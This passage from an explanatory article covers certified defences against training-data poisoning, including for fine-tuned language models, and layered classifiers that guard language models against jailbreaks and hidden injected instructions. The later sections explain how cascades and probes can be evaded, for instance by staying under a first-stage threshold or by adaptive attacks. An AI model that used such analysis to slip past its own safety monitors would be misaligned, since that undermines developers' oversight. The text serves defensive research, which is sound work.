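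The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a member, so it holds for any deterministic learning algorithm, however skilled the attacker is. It also covers an attacker who knows the hash function and uses it to place each inserted example in a different part.

The result is also useful if the operator's data are already poisoned. If the poisoned set differs from a clean set by at most 11 insertions and removals, training on the clean set would have produced the same decision. That decision may still be wrong, since the certificate guarantees only that the poisoning did not change it.

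### The cost of small parts

With k parts, even a unanimous vote can withstand at most k/2 changes, so a larger certificate requires more parts, each with fewer examples. To withstand 100 inserted messages in a training set of 10,000, an operator needs at least 200 parts of about 50 messages each.

Levine and Feizi's original results show the drawback. In the table, the median certificate is the number of insertions or removals at which half of all test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

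| Data | Parts | Images per part | Median certificate | Accuracy of the ensemble | Average accuracy of a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |

On MNIST, the better median corresponds to about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best median was nine insertions or removals among 50,000 images, which covers only four altered images. Using more parts lowered the median, because members trained on fewer images agreed less often on the right answer. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble was right on fewer than half of the test images even without an attack, so it had no median certificate.

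On MNIST with 3,000 parts, members were right only about half the time, but their combined vote was right 93% of the time. This is possible because the wrong votes can split among nine wrong digits. A spam filter has only one wrong answer for each message, so members that are often wrong would do more harm.

If attackers can change only labels, every member can learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0% and gave a median certificate of 392 flipped labels. But the method requires trustworthy unlabelled data, which the operator of a spam filter rarely has, since spammers write many of the messages.

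### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for bagging itself. Each member trains on s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a set of n. If an attacker alters r of the n examples, a sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The attacker may control the votes of all the other members. The decision is therefore safe, apart from a tiny rounding term, as long as the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, is greater than

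2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^s].

If 100 of 60,000 training images are altered and each member trains on a sample of 100 images, about 15.4% of samples contain an altered image. The winning class then needs to lead by more than 30.7 percentage points, for example 66% to 34%. With 1,000 members trained on such samples, Jia and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 91.1% of MNIST test images when an attacker poisoned 100 training examples.

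The samples have to be small. In standard bagging, s equals n, and any given example appears in about 63% of the resamples. A single altered example could then control a majority of the members, so even a unanimous vote gets no certificate. Levine and Feizi similarly note that if each member trains on a random half of the data, as is often recommended for accuracy, one poisoned example would reach half the ensemble.

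Jia and colleagues' guarantee is probabilistic. It applies to a vote over all possible samples, which are far too many to train on, so they estimate the lead from the members they do train and allow for sampling error. The certificate may still be too high, with a small probability that the operator chooses in advance. They also prove that, without assumptions about the learning algorithm, no method can give a larger certificate from the same information.

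Fixed parts avoid the sampling error and expose at most slightly more members to flipped labels. In Levine and Feizi's example, an attacker flips 200 of 60,000 labels and each member trains on 50 examples. Random sampling exposes 15.4% of members on average, while fixed parts expose at most 16.7%. Published certificates for the two methods are not directly comparable because Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change and Levine and Feizi count it as two.

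### One poisoned training set, many decisions

An individual certificate assumes that the attacker can choose the poison for one test item. In practice, the same poisoned training set affects every decision, and poison that changes one decision may not change others. Suppose three members classify three messages as follows.

| Message | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Wrong |
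| B | Wrong | Right | Right |
| C | Right | Wrong | Right |

The vote is right about all three messages, but one inserted training example could make it wrong about any of them, so none is certified against even one change. However, one insertion can spoil at most two of the three decisions, because whichever member the attacker controls is already wrong about one message and can't make that vote any worse.

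Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate such collective certificates for whole test sets. They use an integer program to find the largest number of decisions an attacker can change with a given amount of poison. This problem is NP-hard, so for large test sets they divide the items into groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. Larger groups give better guarantees but take longer to compute. Groups of one give the same result as individual certificates.

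Chen and colleagues also let members share data in a controlled way, using several hash functions that each divide the whole training set. With five hash functions and 20 parts for each, there are 100 members, and each trains on a twentieth of the data instead of a hundredth. One insertion reaches five members. If the members vote 80 to 20, each insertion shrinks the gap of 60 by at most ten votes, so the simple count gives a certificate of six (if the winner also wins ties). Twenty members trained on separate parts would have the same certificate if they voted 16 to 4. The additional members can steady the vote, but they increase the certificate only if they also widen the winner's proportional lead.

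*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, such as networks of linked accounts, in which examples depend on one another. The part an object belongs to must not depend on the value of any other object that an attacker may have poisoned. If poisoning one object can affect d parts, each change can shift the gap by 2d votes. With d = 2, the 36-to-14 vote can withstand only five changes instead of 11.

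### When one classifier does better than the ensemble

A poisoned example seldom gives an attacker complete control of a member, so the original certificates can be far too low. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each member's vote. It then finds the combination of members that changes the ensemble's decision with the fewest flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly.

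Dividing the data also has a disadvantage, which we can see by looking inside the members. Suppose 99 training messages are all labeled "spam", and a classifier outputs the most common label in its training data. The table compares one classifier trained on all 99 with nine members trained on 11 each.

| System and method | Label flips it can withstand |
|---|---|
| Nine members, assuming one flip controls a member | 4 |
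| Nine members, counting the flips each one needs | 29 |
| One classifier with all 99 labels | 49 |

The attacker has to flip 50 labels to change the single classifier's answer. Flipping 30 labels, six in each of five parts, is enough to change the ensemble's answer. The attacker can ignore the other four members, whose labels are unanimous.

The example simplifies one of the classifiers that Mohgaonkar and colleagues study, a support vector machine regularised so strongly that all training examples get the same weight. It classifies a test item by taking a vote of the training labels, weighted by how similar each example is to the item.

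The results on images follow the same pattern. With another strongly regularised classifier on CIFAR-10, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flipped labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. When the two were compared, a single model trained on all the data had significantly higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the single model still had certificates for some images at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set.

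With weaker regularisation, dividing the data into more parts did at first increase the certificates. The calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which are equivalent to simpler models. It covers only flipped labels, so it doesn't replace the original proof when attackers can insert their own examples. But it does show that a large certificate for an ensemble is not evidence that dividing the data made the classifier more robust, since the original method of proof gives a single classifier no certificate.

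### A language model in 500 parts

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the method to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a task. They divided 50,000 example calls to software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. The median certificate against an attacker trying to cause a different valid call was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

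With 500 members, the largest possible certificate is 250, so the members must have been nearly unanimous on at least half of the test cases. In a defence against evasion, such close agreement would be a warning that the members share weaknesses. Here it makes the certificate larger, because the members are separated by their training data and don't have to give different answers.

That separation covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 members start from the same model, so poison in its original training data could affect every one of them. The ensemble is also slow. On a single graphics processor, it took 150 seconds to answer instead of 0.3, although running the members in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

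Longer texts are harder to protect, because changing one word can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained ensembles of 20 members on examples of preferred and rejected answers. With one change to the training data, the first token (a word or part of a word) was certain to stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine changes, this fell to between 10% and 46%. Adding a run-off election to the vote raised the range for nine changes to between 42% and 62%.

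Preventing a particular harmful word is often more important than keeping the wording the same. Suppose 20 members cast ten votes for one word, eight for a second and two for a harmful third, and ties go against the attacker. The attacker can make the second word win by changing two votes, but needs to change six to make the third win. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the number of changes needed for the harmful word to win.

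In every test, the ensembles also reduced the success rate of an existing attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificate can't explain this result, because poison spread evenly over 10% of the data would reach all 20 parts, and 20 members can withstand at most ten changes. An attack designed to defeat the ensemble might succeed more often.

### Why the proof does not cover evasion

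The poisoning proof works because the operator decides which member receives each training example. When the ensemble is in use, however, every member receives the same message. An attacker can therefore change all 50 votes by rewording that message, even if the decision was certified against the poisoning of up to 11 training examples. This is more likely when members are similar, because a rewording that fools one can also fool the others.

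A similar proof is possible if the operator divides the input among the members. Levine and Feizi describe such a defence for images, against an attacker who can place a small patch anywhere in the picture. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and each of eight members sees only a vertical band four pixels wide. A patch five pixels wide can overlap at most two bands, so it can change at most two votes. If the members vote 7 to 1, the patch can reduce this to 5 to 3 but can't change the decision. The guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker who can alter pixels all over the image, because that attacker can reach every band.

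Ghitu and Wicker describe a related defence for language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The model answers from each document separately, and the system then combines the answers, so one corrupted document can directly affect only one answer.

The 2009 ensemble that split SpamAssassin's tests among its members also divided the input, because each test belonged to only one member. If such an ensemble had 50 members and decided by majority vote, the same count as for poisoning would apply, and a 36 to 14 decision could withstand changes to 10 or 11 tests, depending on how ties are broken.

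But one edit can disable several tests, and the operator can't control how many. The proof guarantees that the decision will stay the same if a spammer changes up to a certain number of tests, but far fewer edits may be enough to change it.

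## Combined classifiers that guard language models

Companies that offer language models to the public face much the same problem as operators of spam filters. Some users keep rewording a request until the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt that achieves this is called a jailbreak. One defence is to screen prompts and answers with classifiers and refuse the request when they flag a problem.

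*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Anthropic's Claude models. The system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after its "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, from which the developers generate training examples. All the authors work at Anthropic, which also ran the evaluation.

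### An exchange classifier and a probe

Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. An answer can look harmless when it is classified without the prompt, so the new system instead uses an exchange classifier, a smaller language model that reads both. It reads the answer as it appears, a few tokens at a time, and evaluates each part in context.

The other member is a probe. As a language model processes text, its layers produce lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe is a linear classifier that computes a score from them:

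z_t = W·ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t contains the activations of all layers at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

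The probe is harder to train because each label describes a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position in proportion to the exponential of the averaged score. If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, 0 and 3, the positions receive 0.2%, 4.7% and 95% of the weight. As a result, the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange adds little to the training error, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

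In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the external classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

It refuses if this weighted average exceeds a second threshold. The design is therefore both an ensemble and a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute selects the inputs for a second stage that uses more.

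### Attacks, refusals and computing cost

To test four versions of the system, Anthropic paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Language models graded the answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | User traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
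|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then average of probe and exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. In the earlier cascade, the first stage read everything, used about a third as much compute per input as the second, and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

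Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% for a large Claude model. It also reports that the final system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, which refused 0.38%. The paper's table shows a smaller improvement over Anthropic's newer version of the old design, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. These rates count all refusals, including any that were justified.

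The evidence on robustness is weaker because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as easy to break as the earlier cascade, and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The tests also differed, because the classifiers did not all guard the same model, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades.

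Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Nobody in the reward programme found one against the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, for testing versions of the system, but the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own programme.

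### Different scores and different errors

The evidence for averaging the two classifiers comes from another test, which used a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts had never been used for training. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier or pair to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, almost as low as the exchange classifier's. Averaging the two gave a substantially lower rate than either alone. Combining the exchange classifier with a smaller external one helped only modestly.

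The weights for each pair were chosen on the same exchanges used to test it. Since a weight can be 0 or 1, a pair tuned this way can't do worse on those exchanges than its better member. The resulting bias is probably small for the pair that combines the probe and the exchange classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well as the best ones.

To explain the improvement, Cunningham and colleagues computed Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two classifiers rank the exchanges by how suspicious they are. The correlation was lower between the probe and the exchange classifier than between the two external classifiers. They conclude that the probe uses signals that complement those of the external classifiers.

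But two classifiers can have a low rank correlation and still make the same errors. If both miss the same 100 of 7,000 attacks and rank the other 6,900 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is only about 0.04. The lower success rate of attacks against the pair is better evidence that the probe and the exchange classifier have different weaknesses, at least on this set.

For errors themselves, the relevant formula appears in work by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. If two classifiers miss shares p1 and p2 of the same inputs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

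p1 p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2)).

If each misses 2%, both miss 0.04% when ρ is 0 and 0.63% when ρ is 0.3, nearly 16 times as many.

Some of this correlation may come from differences between the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an unprotected model twice with the same method and found that success on each request correlated at 0.62 between the two runs. When they attacked safeguards separately and compared them in pairs, leaving out the strongest one, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65, which they could not distinguish from the result with no safeguard. Much of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. Cunningham and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing pairs on the same exchanges.

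### An attacker who adapts to both

Even if the two classifiers' errors were uncorrelated on the fixed set, that result would apply only to that set. Neither it nor Hsu and colleagues' theorem on independent failures would cover an attacker who tries many versions of a request and reuses one that fools both classifiers. If each classifier independently missed 2% of 10,000 versions, about four would get past both.

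Anthropic's paid testers attacked the complete system and could adapt to its refusals, so their results are more relevant than those from the 7,000 fixed exchanges. But the results don't isolate the benefit of averaging. To do that, Anthropic would have had to test a second version under the same conditions, with the probe selecting exchanges and the external classifier alone judging them.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on one small open model, a probe of a middle layer blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests and none of the 100 that an adaptive attack had optimised. Their probe was simpler than Anthropic's, which uses every layer, so this does not show that Anthropic's would fail in the same way.

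They also measured how well testing each safeguard separately predicts the performance of the complete system. Their seven safeguards formed an OR ensemble, in which any one could block a request. The prediction in the table is the share of requests on which every member had failed when attacked separately.

| System | Attack success against the best single member | Predicted for the system | Measured for the system |
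|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the strongest | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

The seven-member system relied almost entirely on one member, a language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. The other six together did better than the best of them alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted when the attack targeted the complete system. The two probes together did no better than the stronger one alone, within the margin of error.

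The complete system refused more harmless requests than separate tests of its safeguards suggested. On 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused only 8%. When each safeguard was tested separately, at least one caused a refusal for 60% of the requests, but the complete system refused 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that none had caused alone. These figures come from small open models and a different set of safeguards, so they do not predict the error rates of Anthropic's system.

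### When the first stage misses

Unlike this OR ensemble, Anthropic's cascade combines its two conditions with AND. It refuses only if the probe's score exceeds the first threshold, say 0, and the average exceeds the second, say 2.

| Probe's score | External classifier's score | Weighted average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Refused |
| 4 | 0 | 2.2 | Refused |
| −0.5 | 8 | 3.3 | Passes |

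The third exchange has the highest average, but the system never computes that average because the probe's score is too low for the exchange to reach the external classifier. The second exchange shows that a high score from the probe can be enough to satisfy the AND even if the external classifier's score is neutral.

If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%. Improving the second stage cannot raise this above 98%. The cascade is also no harder to evade than its first stage, because an attacker who stays below the first stage's threshold does not have to fool the external classifier in the second.

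This is less of a weakness than it would be if both stages were equally strict. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, more than 100 times as much as the system refuses, so an exchange has to look quite harmless to avoid that stage. The probe also scores the answer as the model writes it, so an attack that scores low at the beginning can still be sent to the second stage if its score later exceeds the threshold.

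An OR rule would let the external classifier catch what the probe misses, but that classifier would have to read every exchange, which would remove the saving. A cascade saves computation by accepting the first stage's decision on most exchanges, including those where the first stage misses something harmful.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, uses a different cascade. The probe has two thresholds. A low score passes the request, a high score flags it immediately, and a language model decides only the cases in between. The language model still cannot catch a harmful request that the probe passes, and it also cannot overrule the probe when a high score flags a harmless one.

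Consulting the language model on 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although most of the confidence intervals overlapped. The error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a classifier can have a low error and still miss many attacks. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% but missed 20.65% of the harmful requests that another model had disguised, and the probe selected for the cascade missed 42.46%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

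### A guarantee for a vote over layers

These systems come with measurements but no certificate. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, offer something closer to one for AEGIS, a detector of instructions that an attacker has hidden in documents for a language model to read. It computes a score from the activations at each of several layers:

S_l = w_l · h_l.

Here h_l contains the activations at layer l, and w_l is a direction of length 1 that separates instructions from other text. In the version covered by the guarantee, a layer votes for an alarm if S_l reaches its threshold b_l, and the system flags the document if at least Γ layers vote for one.

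If a harmless document does not trigger layer l, its activations at that layer must move by at least R_l = b_l − S_l to trigger it. Chen and colleagues claim that the smallest change that causes the whole ensemble to raise a false alarm is exactly R_(Γ), the Γ-th smallest of these distances.

The proof shows only that R_(Γ) is a lower bound on the size of change needed to get the document flagged. Any smaller change can trigger at most Γ − 1 layers, so the document remains unflagged. For the bound to be exact, some change of size R_(Γ) would have to trigger Γ layers at once, and the proof does not show that one exists.

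There may be no successful attack at the claimed radius. Suppose the system needs two votes, each of two layers is a distance of 1 from its threshold, and the layers' directions are at right angles. The claimed radius is 1. But the proof assumes that the attacker adds the same vector to the activations of both layers, so that vector must include a change of 1 in each direction. The shortest such vector has a length of √2, about 1.41. If the directions are opposite, no vector triggers both layers. The claimed radius would be exact if the attacker could choose a separate change for each layer and the size of the attack were the length of the largest change.

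The guarantee still holds despite the error, because the true radius can only be larger than claimed. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only false alarms. Changes within the radius cannot get a harmless document flagged, but an attacker may still be able to alter a malicious document so that it passes.

A similar argument does work for evasion. If A layers vote for an alarm and Γ votes are needed to raise one, an attacker must push at least A − Γ + 1 of those layers below their thresholds. Suppose three layers exceed their thresholds by 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and an alarm needs two votes. The attacker must then push two layers below their thresholds, so a change that lowers every score by less than 0.5 fails. Chen and colleagues do not present this argument. Their main experiments also add up standardised scores by default instead of counting votes, so the published guarantee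 does not cover the detector they mostly tested.

Chen and colleagues separately derive an upper limit on the false positive rate, assuming that the layers err independently. With three layers, two votes needed to raise an alarm and a 10% false positive rate for each layer, the limit is about 14.6%, higher than the rate for one layer. The exact rate under independence would be 2.8%, but independence is doubtful, as they acknowledge, because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

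Chen and colleagues tested AEGIS on eight kinds of attack, none designed to evade it. On Qwen3-4B, the language model in their main experiments, AEGIS missed at most 0.21% of any kind. On Llama3.1-8B, it missed up to 3.9% with the default seven layers and up to 22% with three. For Qwen3-4B, the paper's text gives a false positive rate of 0.29%, but its results table gives 0.0290, or 2.9%. The reported accuracy of 98.48% agrees with the table, because a false positive rate of 2.9% and a miss rate of 0.14% would produce it if there were equal numbers of malicious and harmless documents.

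Neither version of the radius guarantees protection against even a one-word edit, because that edit may move the activations by much more than the radius, and by different amounts at different layers. If each edit provably moved the activations at every layer by at most K, a radius of R would protect against any attack that uses fewer than R/K edits, but Chen and colleagues give no such limit.
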